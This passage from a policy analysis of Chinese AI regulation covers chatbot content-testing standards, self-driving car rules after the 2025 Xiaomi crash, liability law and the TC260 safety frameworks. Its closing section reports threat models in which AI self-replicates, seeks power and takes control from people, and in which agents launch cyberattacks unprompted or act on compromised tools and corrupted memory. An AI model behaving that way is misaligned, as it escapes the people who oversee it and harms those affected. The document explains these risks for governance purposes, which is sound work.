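The testing standard emphasizes political content most, but it also covers many other risks. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight come under "core socialist values". Several of these are political, such as subverting state power and harming the national image, but the group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine risks concern discrimination, and the other 14 include breaches of privacy, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

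The quotas for test questions show the priorities more clearly than the list does. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, and each of the others needs at least 20. That makes at least 400 questions on core socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The developer can distribute the remaining 870. The refusal test, which has the strictest pass mark for a model's behaviour, is only required to cover the first two groups.

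The companion measures focus mainly on harm to users, and they ban emotional manipulation and flattery that leads to dependence. But their list of prohibited content starts with national security and the socialist system.

The standard includes almost nothing on dangerous capabilities. None of its 31 risks concerns a model that helps someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or one that resists being shut down. A question about explosives might fall under terrorism or other illegal content, but the standard does not require anyone to measure what the model can do. The companion rules moved slightly further from the subject during drafting. Article 3 of the draft made preventing "misuse and loss of control" (滥用失控) an aim of supervision, but the final version omits the phrase.

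In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual mistakes than the others. This is much stronger evidence than China Media Project's single question to three chatbots. But Chinese models also learn from censored text, and their developers must follow other laws, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the rules on generative AI. The study also does not test the November 2025 standard, since it used earlier models.

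Content rules are arguably useful for safety even if their main purpose is political. To comply, a company needs question banks, trained reviewers, monitoring staff and routine retesting after updates. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, hidden flaws that let someone trigger bad behaviour in a model. Regulators have gained practice in holding back models through the filing system. If the government wanted to add questions about biological weapons to the test bank, it could build on these existing processes.

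However, much of the work would still be new. The present tests score one answer at a time. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators would have to give it tools and hours to work, and specialists would have to judge the result. The pass mark would have to change too. The current standard would pass a chatbot that gives an offensive answer to one question in twenty, which is a nuisance, but it would also pass a model that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon once in a thousand attempts, and even that rate could be catastrophic.

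## Intelligent vehicles: road tests, model approval and technical standards

Vehicles need much stricter rules than chatbots, because a car that failed to brake one time in ten would soon kill someone. In 2017 the State Council named automated driving as a field for early safety law, and ministries have since set requirements, in seconds and newtons, for a driver's control over a car.

China sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the human is still the driver and has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives, and a person has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over, as long as it stays within set limits such as certain roads or weather. The border between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for safety law because that is where the driver changes from the human to the system.

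### From a 2020 target to tests on public roads

MIIT's action plan for 2018 to 2020 turned the general ambition into a target for vehicles. In DigiChina's translation, the plan called for a reliable, secure, real-time computing platform for connected vehicles by 2020, with its own standards and support for "highly autonomous driving (HA level)", roughly today's Level 4. It also called for facial recognition with a detection rate above 97 per cent in complex moving scenes, but gave no comparable figure for cars, such as a crash rate. The industry could meet the vehicle target without selling any self-driving cars, because the target concerned what the platform could support.

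In April 2018 MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport issued the first national rules for road tests. A company had to test its car on a closed track and have an outside laboratory check the results. It also needed accident insurance of at least 5 million yuan per car and a trained test driver in the driver's seat. City or provincial authorities decided on each application and chose the roads.

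New national rules replaced the earlier ones in September 2021 and extended coverage to trial services that carry people or goods. Cities apply them through joint groups of officials. Under draft city rules from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), the bureau coordinates the work and checks whether MIIT has approved the car. The transport bureau oversees trial services, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle crashes.

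*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the rules, summarises what several other places require. Companies in Tianjin submit a declaration that their car is safe, with an outside evaluation, for three city authorities to confirm. In Jining and Jiangmen, a car generally needs at least 240 hours or 1,000 km of road tests before it can carry people or goods. Xinjiang requires 5,000 km if the safety officer, who can intervene, is not in the car. Companies in Jiangmen must complete 200,000 km of tests and 100,000 km of trial service, and carry 10,000 passengers, before they can offer paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

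Tests at the lower thresholds reveal obvious faults but cannot show that a car is safe. Most human drivers cover far more than 1,000 km between crashes, so a car could complete the test without a crash and still be much less safe than a human driver.

### Getting a model approved

Before a company can sell a car that has passed road tests, MIIT must approve the model and list it in its vehicle catalogue. In July 2021 the ministry issued opinions on approving connected vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* says they require makers to define the conditions in which a system can operate and to do their own safety assessment before production. Makers must also manage data security, cybersecurity, software updates, technical faults and the dangers that arise when a system works as designed but meets a situation it cannot handle. The opinions also barred makers from adding or changing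 automated driving functions through software updates without approval.

A carmaker needs MIIT's approval for every new model, so it has a strong reason to follow the opinions even though they carry no fines.

In November 2023 four ministries opened a pilot for Level 3 and 4 car models that were ready for production. Each carmaker applied jointly with a company that would operate the cars, with support from a host city. The carmaker then had to pass product tests and a safety assessment before the cars could use designated roads. The ministries announced the first nine groups in June 2024.

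The table sets out what a maker has to show at each stage, including under the two standards that take effect in 2027.

| Stage | What the maker must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Road test, 2018 rules | Track results checked by a laboratory, insurance, a trained test driver | City or provincial authorities |
| Road test or trial service, 2021 rules | A safety declaration with supporting tests; earlier road tests before carrying people or goods | Joint group of city authorities |
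| Model approval, 2021 opinions | Defined operating conditions, a safety self-assessment, control of data and updates | MIIT |
| Level 3 and 4 pilot, 2023 | A production-ready model that passes tests and a safety assessment | MIIT and three other ministries |
| Level 2 standard, from January 2027 | Track tests, road tests and design documents | Testing body, then MIIT |
| Level 3 and 4 standard, from July 2027 | Safety management, a safety file and confirmation tests | Testing body, then MIIT |

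### The Xiaomi crash

The special procedures for Levels 3 and 4 did not cover the systems most people were using. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, and three people died. The driver had been using navigation assistance, a Level 2 function that steers, brakes and changes lanes along a chosen route.

Xiaomi published a timeline three days later. The driver switched the function on at 22:27:17, while driving at 116 km/h. The car gave a distraction warning one minute later and a warning to hold the wheel at 22:36:48. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic to the other side. At 22:44:24 the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over one second later, steering and braking, and the car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was 97 km/h.

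The driver had two to four seconds between the obstacle warning and the impact. The timeline comes from the manufacturer and emphasises the driver's earlier lapses, but it also shows that the system detected the closed roadworks too late for a person to do much.

In February 2025, MIIT and the market regulator issued a notice on model approval, recalls and software updates. On 16 April, MIIT called in carmakers and told them to test driver assistance fully, state its limits and stop exaggerated advertising. According to press accounts of the meeting, companies could no longer call Level 2 functions "autonomous driving" or use customers to test unfinished software. They also had to make fewer over-the-air (wireless) updates and get approval for significant ones.

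Oversight has since become more formal. Since July 2026, carmakers seeking approval for new models have had to meet a mandatory standard on software updates. In August 2026, four government bodies began a one-year campaign to check, among other things, whether carmakers have tested their driving functions properly and whether their marketing matches what the cars can do. A draft notice from October would require at least 30,000 km of reliability tests, and environmental tests spanning two winters and a summer. That would slow companies that are used to releasing a car early and improving it through software updates.

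### The first Level 3 permits

MIIT approved the first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025. Changan's Deepal SL03 may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h, on named expressways in Chongqing. The Arcfox Alpha S may do so at up to 80 km/h, on named motorways in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane.

These limits are much stricter than those for driver assistance, which can operate at 120 km/h. The less capable system can steer at a higher speed because, under the law, a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. The Xiaomi crash showed that human supervision can be a weak safeguard.

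### Where the mandatory standards stand

MIIT has completed a mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4, but neither was in force in early December 2026. Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, reported that the Level 2 standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, follows on 1 July 2027. It replaces a 2024 standard, which was voluntary according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. Makers may not produce, sell or import vehicles that do not meet a mandatory standard. A February 2026 draft of the Level 3 and 4 standard would have given already approved models 13 months to comply, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

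The Level 2 standard will affect far more people at first. About 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance, and over 30 per cent have navigation assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

The work on this standard and its basic approach both predate the Xiaomi crash, though the crash may have added urgency. The drafters' explanatory note (2025) dates the project to January 2024 and describes how the group studied a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. Company representatives then wrote the first complete draft in Tianjin in late April 2025, less than a month after the crash.

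### A driver looks away

The detailed requirements below come from MIIT's September 2025 consultation draft, *Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system*, and the final standard may differ on some numbers. Above 10 km/h, the car must check whether the driver is holding the wheel and whether they are watching the road. If the driver does neither, the warnings must become stronger, and a navigation system must eventually stop the car.

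Suppose a driver is using navigation assistance at 120 km/h and looks down at a phone, with both hands still on the wheel. The table shows how late the car may take each step. The distances assume that the car stays at 120 km/h until the safe stop begins.

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Show a warning, with a sound or vibration | 167 m |
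| 8 | Make the sound or vibration continuous | 267 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to steer at once, with light, sound and vibration | 433 m |
| 23 | Begin the safe stop and switch on the hazard lights | 767 m |
| 31 | Stand still, if it brakes as hard as the draft normally allows | 906 m |

If the driver looks up and takes control after 15 seconds, the car has already travelled 500 metres. If the driver has fainted, the car begins to stop after 23 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for a safe stop in the same lane, takes another 8.3 seconds. Manufacturers may warn the driver sooner or go straight to the strongest warning.

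The timings are different for a driver who lets go of the wheel but watches the road. The first warning may come after 10 seconds, a stronger one after 20 and the safe stop after 30. If the car cannot confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, the first warning must come within 5 seconds.

The system determines whether the car stops in its own lane, in a lane to the right or on the hard shoulder. A system that can suggest or start lane changes itself must also be able to change lanes during a safe stop on motorways and urban expressways, which makes it less likely to leave the car stationary in fast traffic. Simpler systems, which only keep to a lane or change lanes when the driver asks, do not have to stop the car and only have to continue the strongest warning for at least 10 seconds.

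The draft also requires the car to refuse to switch the system on for a time after a forced stop or repeated lapses by the driver. To test this, a driver lets go of the wheel until the stronger warning comes, grips it again, repeats this three times in half an hour, and then tries to restart the system. Before first use, the car must also check that the driver has completed training and read the instructions.

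The driver monitoring tests use at least three adults without glasses, hats, masks or noticeable facial hair, and in the eye tests the adults close their eyes. A camera could pass and still miss a driver in sunglasses, or one glancing at a phone with half-open eyes.

### Test scenarios and pass marks

The drafters based some track tests on the United Nations regulation and others on typical crashes. The table gives examples for passenger cars. "Top speed" means the highest speed a driver can set on the system.

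| Test | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Cones close the carriageway and traffic has to cross to the other side | No collision |
| Overturned car | A car lies across the lane as the test car approaches at top speed | No collision |
| Car cutting in | A car travelling 50 km/h slower moves into the lane and finishes 1.5 seconds from a collision | No collision |
| Hidden obstacle | The car in front starts to leave the lane three seconds before it would hit a stationary car | No collision |
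| Cardboard box | A box measuring 50 cm on each side lies in the lane | No collision, or an impact at a safe speed |

In the cutting-in test, the two cars are about 21 metres apart when the lane change ends. A system that reacted only then would have to brake at about 4.6 metres per second squared, which is firm but well within a normal car's ability. The system can also start braking earlier, because the other car takes three seconds to change lanes.

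The roadworks test closely resembles the Xiaomi crash. It starts at whatever speed the system has set after the car passes the warning signs, so the test is easier for a system that reads the signs and slows down early. If a car's system can operate after dark, the testers repeat all five tests at night.

Each track test needs only one successful run, so a car that failed a scenario one time in ten would have a 90 per cent chance of passing it. Makers also know the scenarios in advance and can prepare for them. The road tests partly make up for this. If a system works on all types of road, it is tested for 72 hours on motorways and urban expressways and another 72 on other roads, but 144 hours is short for finding rare failures. The testing body also examines the maker's design documents.

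### What companies objected to

In May and June 2025 the drafters asked the 137 members of an industry working group for comments. The explanatory note reports 1,764 comments from 64 organisations, followed by meetings in July and changes to the draft. Earlier discussions had covered following distances, the limits of each system and how soon warnings should come.

The products differed too much for one set of rules, so the drafters wrote separate requirements for systems that keep to a lane, systems that change lanes on request and full navigation systems. They left parking systems for a later standard.

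Other road users can also make a rule impossible to follow, so the drafters wrote some duties as things the system "must" do and others as "goals", which it should meet unless outside conditions prevent it. Obeying traffic rules is only a goal. If a car breaks a traffic rule during a road test, the testing body can consult the maker's documents before deciding whether the car failed. This is sensible when another car suddenly swerves across the lane, but it gives the maker's explanation considerable weight.

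The drafters also let a car pass the collision tests with help from its separate emergency brakes. If the driver slows the car by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds by braking, the system may resume its speed by itself. The drafters feared that drivers would avoid braking if every touch of the pedal switched off the assistance.

### When the system is the driver

At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road, so warnings about looking away are no longer enough. Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard “Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems”*, a translated repost of MIIT's explanation, says the car must monitor whether the driver can take over. The February draft required the car to move somewhere it would not obstruct traffic and stop if the driver ignored a takeover request, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

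The system must be at least as safe as a competent driver who is paying attention. This benchmark is demanding because many human drivers are tired or distracted, but MIIT does not express it as a crash rate in its explanation. Testing bodies examine the maker's safety management and safety file, then confirm the results on tracks, on roads and in simulation. A government plan for the car industry from September 2026 sets a higher goal, for automated cars to be much safer than human drivers by 2030.

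A mandatory standard for data recorders in automated vehicles took effect in January 2026. Xinjiang's test rules require recorders that meet this standard, save at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or system failure, and keep the data for a year. The Level 2 draft has its own recording requirements, and under it the driver cannot switch on the assistance unless the recorder is working.

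A driverless taxi that stops safely can still block an ambulance or a tunnel. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes Shanghai's rules of October 2026, under which staff must set out for a stranded driverless test car within 15 minutes of the failure. Each remote safety officer looks after one car, or up to three with official approval. After a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, the company must suspend the activity at once and report within 24 hours.

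Some gaps remain in the national rules. In late 2026, a mandatory test of whether automated cars obey traffic law was still a draft, as was the revised traffic law that would require the test. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) explains that the revised law would also settle who is responsible for violations.

### What "controllable" means in a car

The 2017 plan did not define "controllable". The Level 2 draft defines controllability (可控性) as the likelihood of avoiding harm once a dangerous event occurs, whether through the driver, the system or something outside the car. The driver must be able to override the system's steering by applying no more than 50 newtons of force to the wheel, about the weight of 5 kg. The driver must also be able to switch the system off at any time with a single action. When the system fails or reaches its limits, the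 driver must have time to react.

This is close to the engineering meaning of "controllable", and a laboratory can test much of it. Other requirements still reflect the state's interest in control, which is separate from whether a car obeys its driver. Two mandatory standards due in October 2027 protect the location and mapping data that cars collect, which China treats as a matter of national security. MIIT is also drafting a standard for sending data on safety incidents from cars to company platforms and a national supervision platform.

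The requirement to allow for reaction time may matter more than the limit on steering force. According to Xiaomi, the driver in Anhui overrode the system, and the car responded to the wheel and the brake. The driver had control for the last one to three seconds, which was not enough time to avoid the barrier.

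## Who is responsible when an automated system does harm

When a car gives its driver too little time to react, as in the Anhui crash, someone has to decide whether the driver or the carmaker pays for the damage. In 2017 the State Council asked for research into civil and criminal responsibility and left open whether an AI system could itself be an "AI legal subject".

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes of all kinds, both from 2026, go further. Neither makes the AI system liable. The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's opinion leaves responsibility with the people and organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

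### From the driver to the maker

Shenzhen wrote local rules first, and its regulations on intelligent connected vehicles took effect in August 2022. If an automated car broke a traffic rule, the police dealt with the driver, who also had to pay for any damage the car was responsible for. If a fully automated car had no driver, its owner or manager was held responsible instead. Whoever paid could claim the money back from the maker or seller if a defect had caused the damage. Victims had someone to claim from, but the police could punish a driver for something the software had done.

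The national draft moves that punishment to the company. The State Council submitted it to the NPC Standing Committee for a first reading on 25 August 2026. It has 170 articles, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026), and nine of them form a chapter on automated vehicles. An unofficial translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, defines an automated vehicle as one that performs all the driving tasks within its designed operating conditions. The ordinary rules apply if a car has only driver assistance, which performs only some of those tasks, or if its automated driving is off.

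Before a maker or importer can get approval for a model of automated car, a qualified laboratory must test whether it obeys traffic rules. Once the car is registered, its automated driving may operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and the maker must ensure that nobody can switch it on outside them. Anyone who alters the function without authorisation faces a fine, usually of at least 20,000 yuan. A laboratory that fakes a test faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan.

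Article 97 contains the main rule on responsibility. If a violation occurs while automated driving is on, the maker or importer must submit to the authorities' handling of it (接受处理), as a driver normally would. The translation, "shall handle the matter", could be misread to mean that the company resolves the violation itself. A company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with automated driving has to prove it, for example by showing that a passenger opened a door into traffic.

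The draft does not specify the company's fine. An ordinary driving violation brings a warning or a fine of 50 to 200 yuan, rising to 500 in serious cases, and the article that sets these amounts lists drivers, owners and managers but not makers. The Ministry of Public Security and other departments are to write the details later. A 200-yuan fine would matter little to a carmaker unless the same fault recurred in thousands of cars. Article 101 is a more serious threat because it lets the authorities suspend or ban a driving system they find unsafe and order a recall.

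Article 97 covers only traffic violations, but some press reports overstate its scope. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* reported that manufacturers would be responsible for accidents. A car can crash without breaking a traffic rule, and a fine for a violation does not compensate victims. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

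The draft makes accident insurance compulsory for automated vehicles but leaves the details to the State Council. It also lets the police retrieve a car's data after a crash and requires the carmaker to cooperate. Zheng warned that a carmaker could deactivate its system or tamper with it to avoid liability, and wanted clearer rules on how long companies must keep data and how they must protect it from tampering.

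Standing Committee members discussed the draft on 28 August, as China News Service's *中国拟为自动驾驶划出“法治跑道”* (2026) reported. Xu Hui welcomed a shift from safety rules centred on the driver to rules covering people, vehicles and systems together. Wang Tiemin wanted responsibility to depend on the level of automation. The draft treats Level 3 and Level 4 cars alike, although only Level 3 cars rely on a person to take over. The public could comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese bills usually have three readings, so the draft may still change.

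### What force the court's opinion has

The Supreme People's Court published its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on hearing disputes involving AI in accordance with the law") on 7 September 2026. Its 24 articles cover harm to people, intellectual property, evidence, crime and the work of the courts. In Article 1, the court uses the language of the 2017 plan when it asks judges to help make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, and it adds fairness.

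Zhao describes the opinion as a judicial policy document that creates no new law but carries significant practical authority. It is neither a law nor a formal judicial interpretation, so judges cannot cite it as the legal basis for a ruling. Lower courts still have good reason to follow it, since higher courts can overturn their judgments on appeal. A company cannot be fined for breaking the opinion, but it may lose a lawsuit because a judge used the opinion to interpret the Civil Code.

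The court also left open whether AI-generated works can have copyright and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Its officials said they disagreed too much during drafting to decide. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), the drafters plan to guide judges on such questions through reference cases and written answers until there is enough experience for a rule.

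### Chatbots: fault and notice

Article 3 of the opinion makes ordinary fault the test of liability for AI unless a law provides otherwise. Under this test, the injured person has to show that the defendant did something wrong. Chinese law also has other tests, including no-fault liability, under which the defendant pays even if it was careful.

When deciding fault, judges consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, and what the developer or provider did, and could have done, to prevent harm. They also consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage. Control therefore affects who is liable, and a user who carefully designs a prompt to produce a fake scandal has more control over the result than one who asks an innocent question and gets a false answer.

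The court chose this test partly to protect the industry. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the main dispute during drafting was whether rules would hold back technology. He used the word *anquan* to argue for growth, saying that failing to develop is the greatest *insecurity* (不安全). Members of the court's judicial committee put more weight on restraint. According to People's Court Daily, they said judges should curb the profit motive of AI companies and make them take more responsibility for safety.

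Article 7 adds a notice rule for generative AI. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a teacher has a criminal conviction, and she sends the provider a notice with her real identity and initial evidence. If the provider does not promptly stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, it has to compensate her for the resulting harm. A user who deliberately induced the false statement is also liable, whether or not the teacher sent a notice.

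The rule comes from the "safe harbour" for websites that host other people's posts. Si Yanli, a court official, defended the comparison in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026), saying that a provider cannot review every answer or foresee what users will type. That is true, but a chatbot can repeat a false claim in different words, so the provider cannot delete it as a website would delete a post. The provider might have to block every answer about the teacher, including accurate ones.

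Notice also comes too late for some victims. If the teacher lost her job before she found the false statement, she may get nothing from the provider for that loss unless she can prove some other fault. The problem is worse for someone who has followed dangerous medical advice. Courts had reached different results before the opinion. In China's first case on AI "hallucination", the provider did not have to pay, but a provider did have to pay in another case, in which the AI had invented a criminal accusation.

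Victims of deepfakes can ask a court for an injunction before the main case ends, and the court can order both the user and the AI provider to act.

### Prices, open-source code and proof

The 2022 algorithm provisions ban unfair price differences based on a customer's habits but set no fine of their own. The court's opinion confirms that customers can sue a company whose algorithm charged them an unreasonable price and caused them a loss. This makes the ban more useful, but few people will sue over a hotel room that cost 30 yuan too much, especially when the company holds the records of what others paid.

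Open-source developers get more protection. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) says that a developer who gives away a code module may escape liability if they have publicly explained its functions and safety risks. Judges also consider the licence and the developer's safety measures. According to Shen, the exemption exists because such developers earn nothing from the code and cannot control what others do with it.

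That reason is stronger for a small piece of software than for a powerful AI model. A company that cannot recall a model after release can still test it beforehand. The exemption appears in the opinion's part on intellectual property, and the newspaper's summary refers to "code modules" (代码模块). It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or a claim by someone whose injury the model contributed to.

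The opinion gives claimants some help with evidence. In a copyright case, the owner has to show that the AI generated the disputed content and that it closely resembles the original work. A developer that denies infringement then has to give evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) quotes Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, explaining that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. People defamed by a chatbot often cannot obtain such evidence either, but they generally still have to prove fault.

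### Cars and other physical products

Physical AI products come under product liability, so the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was not at fault. Law professor Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that the court distinguished these products from generative AI, which mainly produces information, because a machine such as an automated car can injure people directly.

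Different liability rules can apply to the same model depending on how it is used. If the model runs a kitchen robot that pours boiling water on its owner, the owner can sue over a defective product. If it runs a chatbot that gives dangerous cooking instructions, a user who follows them and gets hurt probably has to prove that the provider was at fault.

Product liability still requires a defect. According to Sun, judges should consider the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user has. Learning makes this difficult. China's Product Quality Law excuses a maker if science could not have revealed the defect when the product went into circulation. But an automated car may acquire a fault years later through a software update, a kind of change the law was not written for.

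For driver assistance, the opinion makes it harder for carmakers to put all the blame on the driver. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) describes crashes in which the system switched itself off about a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control. Under the opinion, if a car defect and a driver's mistake together cause damage, the victim can sue both the driver and the maker or seller. Judges can order companies to hand over complete driving records when a case requires them. Buyers can also sue over misleading claims about what a car can do.

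In criminal cases, a person who turns on a driver-assistance system is still treated as the driver. In February 2026, China's top court published a guiding case on dangerous driving, which lower courts should follow in similar cases. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reported that drivers remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat while the system is on. ECNS's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026) noted that some drivers had installed devices to defeat the safety monitoring.

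### One crash under three sets of facts

Suppose a car belonging to Gao, a fictional driver, hits the back of a van at the end of a motorway traffic jam. The police find that the car failed to keep a safe distance. The van's driver is badly hurt, and compulsory insurance leaves 500,000 yuan of his losses uncovered. The table assumes that the draft traffic law has passed unchanged.

| | Driver assistance on | Automated driving on | Automated driving on, takeover request ignored |
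|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic penalty | Gao | The maker or importer, unless it proves the violation was unrelated to the system | Probably the maker or importer while the system is on; **no rule on the handover** |
| Compensation to the victim | Gao for her fault; also the maker or seller if a defect contributed | The maker or seller if there was a defect; **otherwise the automated-driving chapter does not say who pays** | Gao if she was at fault, and the maker or seller if there was a defect; **no specific rule on shares** |
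| Later claim against the maker | Possible if Gao or her insurer paid the maker's share, or if advertising misled her | Possible if someone else paid for damage caused by a defect | Possible, but the maker can point to the ignored request |
| Criminal liability | Gao, if the case meets the test for a crime | **No existing offence clearly fits** | **Unclear for both Gao and the maker** |

If driver assistance was on, the van's driver can sue Gao and the maker together, provided he can show the car had a defect. Shen explains that under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot separate the shares. If the court finds Gao 60 per cent responsible and the maker 40 per cent, Gao owes 300,000 yuan and the maker 200,000. If it cannot separate their shares, each owes 250,000. The van's driver can claim from the maker before Gao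 has paid.

Gao was entitled to let the car drive itself while automated driving was on. The maker takes the traffic penalty, but the penalty does not prove a defect, since even a well-designed system will sometimes make a mistake. If the van's driver cannot prove a defect, it is hard to say who owes him the 500,000 yuan, because compensation between two motor vehicles depends on fault under current law, and Gao may have done nothing wrong.

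The *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, which accompanies the translated draft, notes that the draft's general crash rules still apply, but the special chapter does not explain how to apply them when the software is driving. Shenzhen avoided this gap by making the driver or owner pay first. The national pilot for Level 3 and 4 cars also addresses it in advance, by requiring a safety officer in the driver's seat and setting accident liability requirements for the company operating the car, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) of the law firm Han Kun.

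The hardest case is when the driver ignores a request to take over. If the request came ten seconds before the crash and Gao was asleep, a court might make her pay most of the damages. If it came two seconds before, the late warning might be a defect. The draft's chapter on automated vehicles does not set a minimum warning time or define when responsibility passes from the system to the person. An expert told Yicai Global that it also fails to cover systems that switch off moments before a crash. The court's rule on suing driver and maker together mentions only driver assistance, although a judge could apply Article 1172 here too.

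Criminal law may treat Gao more leniently in this third case than in the first. Pi Yong, a legal scholar, argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that a person who fails to take over from an automated system does not commit the crime of causing a traffic accident unless the traffic and criminal laws specifically say so. He also finds that existing offences fit carmakers poorly. He proposes making carmakers responsible for a car's safety both when they build it and while it is in use, and criminally punishing those that refuse to manage the risks if the case is serious. The draft's chapter on automated vehicles gives makers continuing duties, such as providing data and training owners, but does not make neglecting those duties a crime.

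## Loss of control: the safety frameworks of 2024 to 2026 and the rules for AI agents

The draft traffic law lets the authorities suspend a driving system they find unsafe. That power depends on people still being able to switch the system off. The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, also covers AI that people might be unable to stop. TC260 published versions of the framework in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. All three are voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company simply for ignoring them. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued opinions on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction.

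### Three versions in three years

TC260 wrote the first version of the framework to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a reprint by a European project that follows Chinese standards. Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research institutes and leading companies helped with the second. For the third, the committee brought in two specialist bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) adds that the CAC guided the work. The CAC, which can hold back a chatbot's release, therefore also helped shape this voluntary framework.

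The table compares the versions on the main points.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Flaws in the technology; risks in its use | Adds wider effects on society | Keeps all three; lists agents and robots separately |
| Grading | Classify systems by features, functions and uses | Adds an appendix on grading | Grade by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use |
| Severe misuse | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber weapons | Weapons knowledge escaping control | Adds a category for AI-driven cyberattacks |
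| Open models | Flaws pass to models built on them | Easier access also helps criminals | Users can remove safeguards; no fix reaches every copy |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk | A principle for all AI governance | A principle, and a fault that some models already show |

The categories changed less than they appear to have, because the first version already covered wider effects such as job losses. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article from a newsletter on technology policy, also found the electricity use of data centres and students' loss of creativity in that version. TC260 gave these subjects their own heading in 2025. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), however, dates the attention to wider effects to the second version.

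The 2026 additions are more substantial. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides agent risks into four groups: stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. It also lists three cyberattack risks: attack skills spreading to people who can only give instructions in plain language, defences falling behind, and agents starting an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. A rule against malicious users would not prevent the last of these, because nobody involved intends any harm.

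Grading is meant to match precautions to risk. A model that summarises letters in a small office needs few precautions. If a power company uses the same model to operate its grid, the setting alone should raise the grade, and a system that runs without supervision in many cities should rank higher still. In 2024 TC260 had also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed a certain threshold, which it did not specify. Registration would have covered a powerful model before anyone chose a use for it, whereas a grade based on setting and scale depends largely on what happens after release.

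The third version also gives separate safety guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users. It recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision. Its longest appendix, nine pages in the Chinese text, covers how to manage the risks of agents. According to 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on agent permissions, the framework covers agents from design through planning and tool use to retirement.

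Voluntary advice can still affect companies. Wen told 央视新闻 that regulators can measure a business against the framework when they supervise it. A company that expects this has a reason to prepare, though it can start with the recommendations that cost least.

### From a distant possibility to a known fault

In 2024 TC260 listed loss of control under ethics and described it as a future danger. It said AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. The passage gave developers little idea of what to look for. An engineer can test whether a model copies itself, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

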